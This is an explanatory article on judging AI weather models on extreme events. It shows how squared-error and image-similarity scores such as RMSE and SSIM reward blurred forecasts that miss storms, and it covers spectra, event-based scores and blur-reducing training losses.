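# Judging AI weather models on extreme events: why average-error and image-similarity scores mislead, and what event-based scores add

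## AI weather models and how their forecasts are scored

An AI weather model is a neural network trained on records of past weather to make forecasts. Until about 2022, nearly all forecasts for more than a few hours ahead came from physics-based models, which are programs that solve the equations of fluid flow and heat for the whole atmosphere. AI models have since matched or beaten the best of those programs on the scores that weather services normally use, with a small fraction of the computing power, and several services now run them every day. Most of those scores are averages over the globe and over a year or so of mostly ordinary weather. Storms, heat records and downpours make up very little of such an average, so a good score does not show how well a model forecasts them.

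### How the two kinds of model work

Both kinds of model represent the atmosphere as values of temperature, wind, humidity and other variables on a grid that covers the globe at many vertical levels. With points a quarter of a degree apart, or about 28 km at the equator, each level has 1,440 by 721 points, just over a million. A single thunderstorm is smaller than the gap between neighboring points, so a physics-based model has to estimate the effects of anything that small with simplified formulas.

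The usual physics-based benchmark is HRES, the high-resolution single forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Its grid spacing is about 9 km. A 15-day run at that resolution takes around 52 minutes on 64 computers with 128 processor cores each, according to *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the best-known comparison of AI weather models. In 2023, ECMWF refined the grid of its ensemble to the same 9 km, and the old HRES became one member of the ensemble, but published comparisons still use the name.

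GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours earlier. Its developers trained the network on weather records from 1979 to 2019, adjusting it until its predictions came close to the record. Training took about four weeks on 32 of Google's specialised chips, according to Google Research's *FAQ* for WeatherBench 2, and the finished network produces a ten-day forecast on one such chip in under a minute. A ten-day forecast takes forty steps, with the output of each step used as input for the next. Early errors carry into later steps, so the developers also trained GraphCast on chains of up to twelve steps. Pangu-Weather, from Huawei, reduces the number of steps by using separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. A 31-hour forecast takes three steps (24, 6 and 1) instead of 31 hourly steps.

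A forecast's lead time is the interval between its start and the moment it describes. Errors grow with lead time in every model, so a score means little without its lead time. Rasp and colleagues cite estimates that forecasts currently lose useful skill at around ten days.

This kind of training does not require the network to obey the laws of physics. Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, point out that designers build balances such as the conservation of mass into a physics-based model, whereas an AI model can at best learn them in training. A few well-forecast storms are therefore weaker evidence that an AI model will forecast the next one well than they would be for a physics-based model, particularly if the next storm is of a kind that is rare in the training record.

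That record is usually ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis. A reanalysis estimates the weather at every grid point, including those where nobody measured it. A physics-based model makes a short forecast, and a procedure called data assimilation then adjusts the forecast towards the satellite, aircraft and station observations from the same hours. The corrected state becomes the start of the next short forecast. ERA5 covers every hour since 1940 on a grid of roughly 30 km, using the version of ECMWF's model that was current in 2016. ECMWF expects to publish the first years of data from ERA5's successor, ERA6, towards the end of 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026).

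An operational analysis is the same sort of reconstruction, made quickly enough to give today's forecast its starting point. ECMWF's operational analysis uses observations made up to three hours after the forecast's nominal start. ERA5 doesn't have to meet that deadline, and its window for a midnight start extends nine hours past midnight. Many research papers start their AI forecasts from ERA5, which gives them information that a forecaster working in real time would not have had. Rasp and colleagues report that the longer window lowered GraphCast's error by up to 5%.

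In daily service, an AI model has to start from the operational analysis and can depend on it rather closely. Before ECMWF changed its analysis in 2026, Clare, Hahner and colleagues found in tests that the change raised the existing AI model's near-surface temperature errors by up to 20%, and ECMWF had to retrain the model on samples of the new analysis (*Implementation of AIFS v2*). ECMWF is also testing a model that forecasts directly from observations, without an analysis (*From observations to forecasts*, 2026).

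### Single forecasts, ensembles and rare events

HRES and GraphCast each give a single forecast for each place and time. Small errors in the starting state grow quickly, so several outcomes may be consistent with what was known at the start. An ensemble represents this range with a set of forecasts for the same time. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble has 50 members with slightly altered starting states and physics, plus one unaltered control run. If 10 of the 50 members predict gusts above 30 metres per second at an airport, the ensemble gives a 20% probability of such gusts, whereas a single forecast can only give a yes or a no.

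Whether a forecast probability of 20% is high depends on the base rate, the share of cases in which the event occurs. A daily rainfall that a town sees once in ten years has a base rate of about 1 in 3,650, or 0.03%. A 20% forecast is some 700 times that usual risk and well worth acting on, even though the event will probably not happen. The low base rate also makes the share of correct forecasts a misleading score, because a forecaster who never predicts that rainfall is right on 99.97% of days.

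Early AI models nearly all produced a single forecast rather than an ensemble. Developers now build AI ensembles in two main ways. The first is diffusion, used by GenCast, another Google DeepMind model. It starts each ensemble member from random noise and refines it over many passes into a plausible weather map. The second is to train the network directly on a score for probability forecasts, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the distance between a forecast distribution and the value that occurred. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports that this second approach needs only one pass of the network per time step and produced more accurate forecasts than diffusion models in ECMWF's own tests. NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 and Google DeepMind's FGN also use it.

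### What weather services run in late 2026

ECMWF runs its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) alongside its physics-based model. The single version, AIFS Single, entered service on 25 February 2025 (*An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025), and ECMWF announced the ensemble version, AIFS ENS, on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). Second versions of both followed on 12 May 2026. The current ensemble produces 51 forecasts four times a day, each extending to 15 days on a grid of about 31 km (ECMWF, *AIFS ENS v2*). On 4 December, Snell (2026) reported in *AIFS-SUBS* that an experimental offshoot now forecasts six weeks ahead.

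The American weather agency, NOAA, introduced three systems in December 2025. AIGFS makes a single forecast. AIGEFS is an ensemble of 31 members that needs 9% of the computing power of its physics-based counterpart, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). HGEFS combines those 31 members with 31 physics-based ones, and NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* describes the combined ensemble as consistently better than either half.

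Germany's weather service, the Deutscher Wetterdienst, put its model AICON into operation on 2 March 2026. AICON makes a single forecast on a 13 km grid. The service trained it on 15 years of its own analyses instead of the usual ERA5. In the announcement, *Bundesverkehrsminister Patrick Schnieder startet KI-basierte Wettervorhersage des Deutschen Wetterdienstes* (2026), the service said that AICON's near-ground forecasts for the first three days were more precise than those of every other AI model it had tested. It did not name the other models or the score it used.

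Canada chose a hybrid system. It still runs a physics-based model, but gently steers the large-scale pattern towards the forecast of an AI model adapted from GraphCast and leaves the small scales to the physics. Environment and Climate Change Canada (2026) explained that AI models predict the large-scale pattern better at longer lead times but smooth out finer detail, which can degrade forecasts of some kinds of extreme weather. Britain's Met Office has an AI model, FastNet, that is not yet in operation. It performs about as well on average error as the agency's physics-based global model, according to the Met Office's *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts*.

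All of these systems forecast days ahead. AI has been slower to enter routine use in nowcasting, the prediction of rain, lightning or wind over the next minutes to hours. *Artificial intelligence*, an overview by the World Meteorological Organization, describes many AI nowcasting applications as still in testing or pilot projects.

### The usual scores

The standard score for a single global forecast is the root mean squared error (RMSE). To calculate it, one squares the difference between the forecast and the analysis at every grid point, averages the squares over the globe (with less weight near the poles, where the points are closer together) and takes the square root. The result is in the units of the variable, so an RMSE for temperature is in degrees. One of the most quoted RMSEs is for the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about 5.5 km up. A map of that height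 shows the large highs and lows that steer the weather, but it doesn't show rain or gusts.

Anomaly correlation usually accompanies RMSE. An anomaly is a departure from what is normal for the place and date; in WeatherBench 2 the normal value is a smoothed average of ERA5 over 1990 to 2019. Write *f* for the forecast, *o* for the analysed value, *c* for the normal value and *w* for the area weight of each grid point. Then

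ACC = Σ *w*(*f* − *c*)(*o* − *c*) / √[ Σ *w*(*f* − *c*)² × Σ *w*(*o* − *c*)² ]

The anomaly correlation is 1 when the forecast anomalies have exactly the right pattern and near 0 when they are unrelated to the real ones. It does not depend on their overall size. Suppose a model gets the pattern right but halves every anomaly on the map, so that a heatwave 10 degrees above normal appears as 5 degrees above. The factor of one half cancels out of the formula, so the score is still 1. RMSE would show the error clearly, because halving the anomalies makes the forecast wrong almost everywhere.

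Ensembles give probabilistic forecasts, which are usually scored with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). A low CRPS requires a forecast distribution that is narrow but still reflects the actual uncertainty. For a single forecast, CRPS reduces to the absolute error, so single and ensemble forecasts can be compared on the same scale.

Some branches of the field also borrow from computer vision. A nowcasting network typically takes a sequence of radar pictures and predicts the next ones, much as a video-prediction network does. Downscaling, which turns a coarse weather map into a finer one, resembles sharpening a photograph, and other networks predict the next satellite image. Researchers in these areas often report the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the local brightness, contrast and pattern of two pictures and equals 1 when they are identical.

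### The public rankings

WeatherBench 2, which Google Research maintains, is the standard benchmark for global models. Its main scorecards show the global RMSE of single forecasts relative to HRES, and it scores probabilistic models by CRPS relative to ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Entries include GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, GenCast, FGN and Microsoft's Aurora. The scorecards cover only 2020, and a single year has about a one-in-ten chance of including a given town's once-in-a-decade day. Bröcker and colleagues urge caution about evaluations this short for any type of model.

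The scorecards rate rainfall forecasts with a score called SEEPS, which sorts each forecast into dry, light or heavy. SEEPS is the closest the headline scores come to counting events, but its "heavy" category covers roughly the wettest third of wet days at a location, so rain can count as heavy while falling far short of what causes a flood. WeatherBench 2 also uses ERA5 rainfall as the truth, and Google Research itself advises against reading much into the result.

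Newer rankings include Brightband's *Operational WeatherBench*, which scores AI and physics-based models daily on live forecasts, again with standard metrics, and ECMWF's AI Weather Quest, a competition for forecasts several weeks ahead. ECMWF ranks entrants by the ranked probability skill score, which is related to CRPS and applies to forecasts that assign probabilities to ordered categories. NOAA has no ranking, but it has published ongoing verification of its AI systems since June 2026, as the National Weather Service's *Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification* (2026) announced.

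The organisers are careful not to overstate what their rankings show, although leaderboard readers tend to focus on the top entry. Google Research declines to name a best model, saying that no single metric fits every use. The advisory board of the AI Weather Quest asked for a similar disclaimer, according to a meeting summary from ECMWF (2026).

Bröcker and colleagues leave open whether it is circular to train a model on a score and then judge it by the same score. GraphCast learned by minimising squared error, and WeatherBench 2 ranks it by the square root of the mean squared error. AIFS Single also learned by minimising squared error, as did the American AIGFS until July 2026, when the National Weather Service replaced the point-by-point squared error in its training, partly to reduce the blurring of its longer forecasts (*Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System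 (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)*, 2026). A model can also improve in ways that barely change these scores. Clare and colleagues found that the rising and sinking air of the tropical circulation became realistic in shape and strength in the second version of AIFS Single, with no direct gain in the verification scores.

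## What a low squared error rewards

When several outcomes are possible, the single forecast with the lowest expected squared error is their average, even if the average itself could never happen. This follows from the score and holds for every kind of forecaster. Let *Y* be the wind speed that will occur at some place, known in advance only as a range of values with probabilities. Let *μ* be the mean of those values and *x* the speed that the forecaster names. Then

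E[(*x* − *Y*)²] = (*x* − *μ*)² + Var(*Y*)

This follows from writing *x* − *Y* as (*x* − *μ*) + (*μ* − *Y*) and squaring it. The cross term averages to zero because the mean of *Y* is *μ*, so the expected squared error is (*x* − *μ*)² plus the variance of *Y*. The variance does not depend on the forecast, so this sum is smallest when *x* = *μ*, which makes the first term zero.

A network trained on squared error therefore learns to predict the conditional mean, the average of all the weather that could follow from a starting state. Six hours ahead, the possible outcomes are nearly alike and their average looks like real weather. A week ahead, the lows and fronts are in different places in each outcome, so averaging flattens them. At longer lead times, the average approaches the normal weather for the date. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and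 colleagues, 2026) connects this property of squared error with a tendency to predict too few extremes. In its comparison of forecasts for 2022, the AI models (Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora) predicted record-breaking heat, cold and wind less often than they occurred.

### A storm in one of three cells

Suppose a storm will bring 30 m/s winds to one of three neighbouring grid cells, each equally likely, while the other two have 6 m/s winds. The table compares three forecasts by their mean squared error (MSE) over the three cells.

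| Forecast for cells 1, 2, 3 (m/s) | MSE if the storm strikes cell 1 | MSE if it strikes cell 2 or 3 | Expected MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 6, 6 (a sharp guess) | 0 | 384 | 256 |
| 6, 6, 6 (no storm) | 192 | 192 | 192 |
| 14, 14, 14 (the mean) | 128 | 128 | 128 |

A gale begins at about 17 m/s. A storm is certain, but the two forecasts with the better scores never predict a gale. Only the sharp guess would lead anyone to take precautions, and it has the worst expected score of the three.

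The reason is the double penalty. If the forecaster puts the storm in cell 1 and it strikes cell 2, the forecast is 24 m/s too high in cell 1 and 24 m/s too low in cell 2. Each error adds 24² = 576, and the average over three cells is 384. A forecaster who predicted no storm is wrong only in cell 2 and gets 192. Placing a real storm one cell out therefore gives twice the mean squared error of missing it. This has long been a nuisance for weather services comparing physics-based models, because a finer grid produces more small features that can end up in the wrong place. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) points out that the penalty does more harm in training, where the network learns to avoid it by weakening features it cannot place. Neighbourhood scores, which give credit for near misses, were designed for this problem.

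The mean smooths the storm more when its location is less certain. If the forecaster is 80% sure of cell 1 and gives each of the others 10%, the mean is 25.2, 8.4 and 8.4 m/s. The storm is recognisable but too weak, and this forecast has an expected MSE of about 65, against 77 for the sharp guess. If the storm is equally likely to strike any of ten cells, the mean is 8.4 m/s in every cell, which is only a breeze. A model that always predicts the mean can therefore show a storm at nearly full strength a day ahead but show hardly any sign of it a week ahead.

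Replacing squared error with absolute error doesn't help. Forecasting the median minimizes expected absolute error, and since each of the three cells has a two-in-three chance of 6 m/s, the median forecast is 6 m/s everywhere, with no storm. Its expected absolute error is 8 m/s, compared with 10.7 m/s for both the sharp guess and the 14 m/s forecast.

Anomaly correlation also gives the blurred forecast a higher score on average. If the normal wind is 6 m/s in every cell, the sharp guess has a correlation of 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, or 0.33 on average. The forecast of 14 m/s everywhere has a correlation of 0.58 wherever the storm strikes, because it puts some of the anomaly in every cell. Anomaly correlation does not depend on the overall strength of the anomalies, so the blurred forecast's score is no lower for being too weak.

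Global RMSE also changes little when a model makes large errors over a small area. For example, if a model's wind forecasts have an RMSE of 3 m/s over a million grid points, missing a storm by 24 m/s at 100 of those points raises the RMSE to only about 3.01 m/s. *WeatherBench* (2020), the predecessor of WeatherBench 2, warned that extremes matter greatly to society but add little to RMSE because they are rare. It recommended evaluating them separately but did not do so itself because there was no agreed definition of an extreme. Munim (2025), in *Breaking the Statistical Similarity Trap in Extreme Convection Detection*, credits a similar remark to WeatherBench 2, but the remark's wording matches the 2020 paper.

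These two problems need different remedies. Scoring a smaller region around the storm track stops the rest of the globe from diluting the error, but squared error still favours a blurred storm. It does so even in the example, where the map contains only the three cells at risk.

### The same argument for large and small features

A weather map is a sum of waves of different lengths, much as a sound is a sum of pitches. The long waves are the large highs and lows, and the short ones are fronts, storm cores and other detail. Squared error over the globe equals the sum of the squared errors of the waves, so the argument for the mean applies at each wavelength.

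Subich and colleagues work out how strongly a forecast should vary to get the lowest squared error. Scale the real variations so that their standard deviation is 1. Let the forecast variations have standard deviation *σ* and correlation *ρ* with the real ones. The expected squared error is

1 + *σ*² − 2*σρ*

and it is smallest at *σ* = *ρ*. Suppose that a model can predict waves of some length with a correlation of only 0.4. If its forecasts contain waves of realistic strength, the expected error is 1.2. Leaving the waves out altogether gives 1.0, and shrinking them to 40% of their real strength gives 0.84. Whenever the correlation is below one half, realistic detail scores worse than no detail. Short waves become unpredictable first, so squared error removes them first.

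This happened during the training of a coarse version of GraphCast, in temperature waves about 400 km long at a height of roughly 1.5 km. The forecast waves soon weakened until their strength relative to the real waves was close to their correlation with them (called coherence in the paper). They strengthened somewhat again as the network learned to predict them. When training moved on to chains of up to twelve forecast steps, or three days, the longer forecasts became smoother.

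Changing the network design would therefore not be enough to remove the blur. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) derives mathematically how global maps lose small-scale energy. It argues that most of the blur people have attributed to particular architectures comes from the choice of training loss, the score that a network minimises as it learns. The experiment by Subich and colleagues described below supports this view, because it sharpened GraphCast's forecasts by changing the loss but not the architecture.

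### WeatherBench 2's criticism of its own headline scores

The best-known criticism of RMSE in AI forecasting comes from the WeatherBench 2 paper (Rasp and colleagues, released in 2023 and published in a journal in 2024), which introduced the benchmark that uses RMSE most prominently. The paper's findings about particular models are dated, since they mostly concern GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and an earlier network by Ryan Keisler, but its argument about the scores still applies.

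The design follows the routine checks of ECMWF and the World Meteorological Organization. Each model makes forecasts starting at midnight and noon UTC on every day of 2020. Before scoring, the software averages all forecasts onto a grid of 1.5 degrees, about 170 km at the equator, so that models with coarse grids are not at a disadvantage. It compares AI models with ERA5, but it compares HRES with ECMWF's own analysis, because HRES would otherwise have an error at the moment its forecast starts. The headline variables are pressure, temperature, wind and humidity at various heights, plus 24-hour rainfall.

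Coarse averaging removes the smallest features from every model's forecasts, which reduces the double penalty. The paper reports that the relative differences between models stayed much the same at other resolutions. Subich and colleagues nevertheless caution that, even on a coarse grid, a model can do better in this kind of comparison because of better-judged smoothing rather than forecasting skill.

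Rasp and colleagues describe the AI models as "hedging their bets" by predicting the mean of the possible outcomes. Averaging produces blurry maps that never look like a real state of the atmosphere, but they still score well on RMSE and anomaly correlation.

The ensemble mean shows how much averaging alone can lower RMSE. It is the average of the 50 members of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and nobody regards it as a realistic picture of the weather. Yet it had a lower RMSE than HRES from about two days ahead for temperature and pressure, and from about twelve hours ahead for wind and humidity. In 2020 the ensemble's grid was twice as coarse as HRES's, so finer resolution cannot explain its lower error.

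**Power spectra.** A power spectrum shows how much of the variation on a map comes from waves of each length. WeatherBench 2 calculates it along circles of latitude and averages the results between 30 and 60 degrees in both hemispheres. A model that blurs has too little energy at short wavelengths. The spectrum of HRES hardly changed with lead time. For humidity, wind and rain, the AI models lost much of their small-scale energy between 6 hours and 3 days ahead and little after that. WeatherBench 2 links this to training, which rewarded accuracy over the first one to three days and so taught the networks the amount of blur that suited that period. The ensemble mean kept getting smoother. For the height of the 500 hPa surface, the AI models instead had too much small-scale energy, which was visible as noise on the map in Keisler's model.

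GraphCast's wind speeds were too low on average, and the bias grew with lead time. Its west–east and south–north wind components showed no such bias. Averaging can produce this result. Suppose the wind will blow at 20 m/s from either the west or the south, with equal chance. The mean forecast has 10 m/s in each component, which is correct on average, but together they make a wind of only 14 m/s. Rasp and colleagues conclude that a model trained on the components separately can fail to represent how they vary together. Pangu-Weather did not have the bias, and the paper does not explain why.

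**Hurricane Laura.** Laura was the most damaging hurricane of the 2020 season. HRES predicted its track and landfall very well up to five days ahead. Pangu-Weather and GraphCast also forecast its track well and its structure reasonably well, but they made the storm too weak in both central pressure and winds. Blur is one likely cause. The coarse grid may be another, since an older version of ECMWF's physics-based model, run on the same quarter-degree grid as the AI models, also made Laura too weak. Rasp and colleagues treat such cases as anecdotal. They also show storm Alex, which struck Europe that autumn. All the models predicted its development well up to four days ahead.

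For rainfall, HRES did best on the categorical score SEEPS and the blurrier forecasts did worse. The order reversed on RMSE. The first version of the paper names the ensemble mean and GraphCast as the blurrier forecasts, and the second names only the ensemble mean. Blurring spreads a downpour into light rain over a wide area, which puts both the dry places and the soaked ones into the wrong category. Both rankings treat ERA5 rainfall as the truth, so neither reliably shows which model forecasts rain best, though the reversal can only have come from the choice of score.

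Average-error scores are most misleading for rain. Most places are dry most of the time, and heavy rain is brief, local, and hard to predict in its exact position. For this reason, Rasp and colleagues call RMSE and anomaly correlation poor choices for rain, and chose SEEPS as the headline score instead.

The paper criticizes RMSE and anomaly correlation but does not examine SSIM or other image scores. It still uses RMSE as the headline score for single (non-ensemble) forecasts of every variable except rainfall, because no one score is enough and the headline scores are meant as a summary to read alongside others. The launch announcement called them "by no means sufficient". The researchers did not regard CRPS as a complete answer either, since it treats each place and time separately and gives no special weight to extremes.

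A low RMSE still shows that a model predicts the large-scale pattern well, and some users want the average of the possible outcomes. A smooth temperature forecast may work well for a company planning gas purchases for a whole region. But someone deciding whether to close a bridge to lorries needs to know about the gust that the smoothing removes.

### How much of the AI models' lead was blur

If blurring lowers RMSE, the AI models' lower errors than HRES might have come partly from blurring rather than better forecasts. *ACE Metric* (2024), which proposes a different score, makes the strong claim that data-driven models often achieved a lower RMSE than operational ones "by producing blurred predictions".

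According to Subich and colleagues, GraphCast's developers had already repeated their comparison under "optimal blurring", the amount of smoothing that gives the lowest error, to show that GraphCast's advantage did not come from smoothness alone. The WeatherBench 2 results also support this conclusion. GraphCast had a lower RMSE than the ensemble mean for the first three to six days, even though the ensemble mean has all the benefit of averaging. However, some of that lead may come from ERA5's longer observation window.

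The claim in *ACE Metric* is therefore too strong for GraphCast. Blur contributed to GraphCast's lead over HRES, but GraphCast also predicted the large-scale weather better. Any RMSE comparison should include the ensemble mean, because a model that beats HRES but not the ensemble mean may have gained its advantage by smoothing.

### Training losses that keep the detail

Subich and colleagues, who work at Canada's weather service, set out to remove the incentive to blur while still producing a single forecast. For waves of a given length, let *P*f be the energy in the forecast, *P*o the energy in the analysis and *C* their coherence. The squared error at that wavelength is

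(√*P*f − √*P*o)² + 2√(*P*f *P*o) (1 − *C*)

The first term penalizes waves of the wrong strength, and the second penalizes waves in the wrong place. A model can reduce the second term by shrinking its waves. The new loss, adjusted mean squared error, replaces √(*P*f *P*o) with the larger of *P*f and *P*o, so shrinking a forecast wave below its real strength no longer reduces that term. In the earlier case with a correlation of 0.4, ordinary squared error was 1.2 at full strength and 0.84 for the shrunken waves. Under the new loss, the error is still 1.2 at full strength but rises to 1.56 for the shrunken waves.

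The researchers retrained an existing GraphCast model with this loss. Retraining took about 26 days of computing on a single graphics processor, compared with around a year for training similar models from scratch. They then compared the original and retrained models' forecasts for 2022, using ECMWF's analysis as the truth.

For Hurricane Ian, both versions placed the storm within about 125 km of its real position five days ahead, but the original made it unrealistically weak. Across that summer's tropical cyclones, the original's storms became weaker with lead time, while the retrained version kept them about as strong as in the analysis. The analysis makes cyclones somewhat weaker than observed, so some bias remains. Position errors were equivalent because large-scale winds steer cyclones, and both versions predict those winds well. The retrained model also gave more realistic wind extremes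 at weather stations. Temperature extremes were already realistic in the original, which suggests that blur matters less for heat than for wind.

A model could also look sharp by adding random detail unrelated to the actual weather. To check for this, the paper treats each group of nine forecasts that started at different times but were valid for the same moment as an ensemble. The group's average was about as accurate as before, and its CRPS improved. The extra detail therefore varied in a useful way and did not make the model worse at predicting the larger pattern.

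A model that improves forecasts of cyclone strength in this way can still rank lower on an ordinary leaderboard. In the calculation above, the realistic waves have a squared error of 1.2 and the shrunken ones 0.84, so a ranking by RMSE favours the blurrier forecast.

Other developers reduced blur in different ways. Google's NeuralGCM combines a physics-based core with a neural network. Its training applied squared error only to a smoothed version of the map and separately rewarded the right amount of small-scale energy. In the second version of the WeatherBench 2 paper, it predicted Hurricane Laura about as well as HRES did. Subich and colleagues note that nobody knows which of these features made its forecasts sharper.

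Ensembles avoid the problem by making many forecasts. In the three-cell example, a third of a good ensemble's members would have a 30 m/s storm in cell 1, a third in cell 2 and a third in cell 3. Every member would contain a gale, although the ensemble mean would be 14 m/s in each cell. GenCast and AIFS ENS both produce ensembles. Evaluators should look at the members as well as the mean, because the mean of even an excellent ensemble is blurred.

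Because of these changes, it is no longer accurate to say that AI models in general blur, but some still do. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026), a set of tests for physical realism, still describes models that make a single forecast as tending to smooth fine detail over time. A model's loss can also change between versions, as AIGFS's did in July 2026, so anyone judging a model needs to know which loss its current version was trained with.

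### Using spectra to test for blur

The most direct test for blur is to compare a forecast's power spectrum with that of the analysis. This should be done separately for each variable and lead time, because a model can be sharp at six hours and smooth at three days, or too smooth in humidity and too noisy in pressure. A simpler check, which Google Research lists among the WeatherBench 2 measures, is forecast activity, the standard deviation of the forecast's departures from normal. If it falls steadily as lead time increases, the model is smoothing out the weather.

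Many papers reduce the spectrum to one number, the effective resolution, which is the shortest wavelength at which the model still behaves realistically. Subich and colleagues put the effective resolution of the original GraphCast at 1,250 km for five-day forecasts, more than forty times its grid spacing. The retrained version reached 160 km, but by a different criterion. The original's figure is the wavelength at which it has lost a quarter of the real energy. The retrained model never loses that much, so its figure is the wavelength at which its longer forecasts begin to have too much energy. *PhysMetrics.Weather* uses a third criterion, the loss of half the energy over five neighbouring wavelengths in a row. Values from different papers are not comparable unless the definitions match.

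The test also works for forecasts a few hours ahead. *GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space* (2026) compares networks trained on squared error with MPAS, a physics-based model. One hour ahead, the better network had about as much detail as MPAS at all scales above 20 km. By three hours it had less, and the smoothing was significant below about 100 km. The other network also added noise at scales of around 50 km. Training on longer chains of steps would have reduced the noise but increased the smoothing, and the developers decided against it because they wanted to capture fast-changing clouds.

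As that noise shows, fine detail is not always real. *Vernier* (2026) describes a downscaling model that estimates surface winds at scales below a kilometre. The version with the lowest average error in wind speed had copied much of its fine pattern from an embedding, a learned numerical description that the network uses. On flat map tiles, the embedding accounted for 71% of the detail between 200 and 800 m that the model had added to its first estimate of the wind. The model learned from weather stations, and errors at stations reveal little about the pattern between them. The developers added a penalty for excessive small-scale energy.

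A spectrum records how much variation there is at each scale but not where it is. Moving every storm on a map 500 km east would leave the spectrum unchanged but make the forecast useless. Rasp and colleagues therefore call a matching spectrum necessary for realism but not sufficient. A spectrum can show that a model got its low RMSE by smoothing, but checking whether the storms are in the right places requires comparing the forecast with the events themselves.

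## What image-similarity scores see and miss

Image-similarity scores compare patterns instead of single grid points. The most common one in weather research is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which dates from 2004 and was meant for photographs damaged by compression or noise. SSIM can reward realistic detail that squared error penalizes, but it can also be almost perfect for a forecast that misses a storm entirely.

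### The formula

SSIM compares two maps through a small window, usually 11 by 11 pixels, that slides across both of them one pixel at a time. Some versions weight all pixels in the window equally, and others give more weight to the centre. At each position, let *μ*f and *μ*o be the mean forecast and observed values in the window, *σ*f² and *σ*o² their variances, and *σ*fo their covariance, which is high when both maps rise and fall in the same places. The local score is

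SSIM = [(2*μ*f*μ*o + *C*₁) / (*μ*f² + *μ*o² + *C*₁)] × [(2*σ*fo + *C*₂) / (*σ*f² + *σ*o² + *C*₂)]

The constants are *C*₁ = (0.01*L*)² and *C*₂ = (0.03*L*)², where *L* is the data range, the span of values the data can take. They keep the fractions stable when the other terms are close to zero. The score for the whole map is the average of the local scores.

The left-hand factor compares brightness, which on a weather map is the local average of rain or temperature. The right-hand factor compares the pattern, including how strongly it varies. Subtracting each factor from 1 makes them easier to interpret:

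1 − brightness factor = (*μ*f − *μ*o)² / (*μ*f² + *μ*o² + *C*₁)

1 − pattern factor = (*σ*f² + *σ*o² − 2*σ*fo) / (*σ*f² + *σ*o² + *C*₂)

Both numerators are squared errors, one in the local mean and the other in the local departures from that mean, so SSIM is closer to squared error than its reputation suggests. *Understanding SSIM* (2020), a critical analysis of the index, cites experiments in which a local squared error explained at least 93% of the variation in SSIM across a range of images.

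The difference lies in the denominators, which make an error count for more where the values are small. For rain in mm/h with *L* = 100, *C*₁ is 1. The brightness factor drops to 0.5 where a forecast spreads 1 mm/h of drizzle over a dry area, but it is 0.96 where the forecast gives 30 mm/h and 40 falls. The drizzle therefore lowers the score more than the 10 mm/h shortfall in heavy rain, although the shortfall matters more for flood warnings. *Understanding SSIM* found the same imbalance in plain grey images, where two nearly black pictures that look alike can score low.

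### A downpour in a single pixel

Take a rain map of 256 by 256 pixels that is dry except for one pixel with 30 mm/h, and a forecast of no rain anywhere. Use an 11 by 11 uniform window and a data range of 100, so that *C*₁ = 1 and *C*₂ = 9. Nearly every window contains only zeros in both maps and scores exactly 1. If the wet pixel is well away from the edge, it falls inside 121 windows. In each of those, the observed mean is 0.25 mm/h and the observed variance is 7.38, while the forecast's mean and variance are zero. The local score is

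1/(0.06 + 1) × 9/(7.38 + 9) = 0.94 × 0.55 = 0.52

The average over all 65,536 positions is 1 − (121 × 0.48)/65,536, or about 0.999. A warning service that counts anything above 20 mm/h as an event would record one miss and no hits. The critical success index (CSI), hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms, would be 0. Changing the constants would not lower the average much, because the map would still score 0.998 if all 121 windows scored zero.

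Forecasting the downpour one pixel to the side lowers the score slightly, from 0.9991 to 0.9988. SSIM therefore also has a double penalty, counting a misplaced storm as wrong both where it was forecast and where it occurred. *ACE Metric* includes a table of common scores that does not mark SSIM as sensitive to slight misalignments. That can be right for a wide storm, because the forecast and observed areas still overlap, but it is wrong for a very small one.

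Many real rain maps are also mostly dry. In *Measuring Sharpness of AI-Generated Meteorological Imagery*, Ebert-Uphoff, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025) compared rain forecasts for a flash flood. Blurring the reference map more and more barely changed the average scores, because most of the map was blank. They used the lowest local SSIM instead of the average. In the one-pixel example, that would give 0.52 instead of 0.999.

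Another remedy is to leave out dry cases. *Efficient Kilometer-Scale Precipitation Downscaling with Conditional Wavelet Diffusion* (Yi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses only radar maps in which at least half the pixels show some echo. SSIM is more informative on such maps, but the scores can't be compared with those from drier maps.

### A storm cloud 10 K too warm

The tops of tall storm clouds are very cold, so satellites can pick them out by temperature. Suppose that a forecaster treats any cloud top below 220 K as dangerous, and that a model's forecast is exactly 10 K too warm everywhere. The pattern is perfect, so the pattern factor is 1. Where the observed temperature is 250 K, the brightness factor is

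1 − 10² / (250² + 260²) = 0.9992

leaving out *C*₁, which is negligible here. A storm cloud at 215 K appears in the forecast at 225 K, where the local score is still 0.999. But 225 K is above the threshold, so the forecast misses the storm, along with every other cloud top between 210 and 220 K. Munim, who studied storm clouds over the Bay of Bengal, calls this kind of mismatch the "statistical similarity trap".

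The score also depends on the temperature scale. In degrees Celsius, 250 K is about −23, and with *L* = 100 the same 10-degree error gives a brightness factor of 0.86. Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues show mathematically that adding a constant to both maps changes SSIM but not RMSE.

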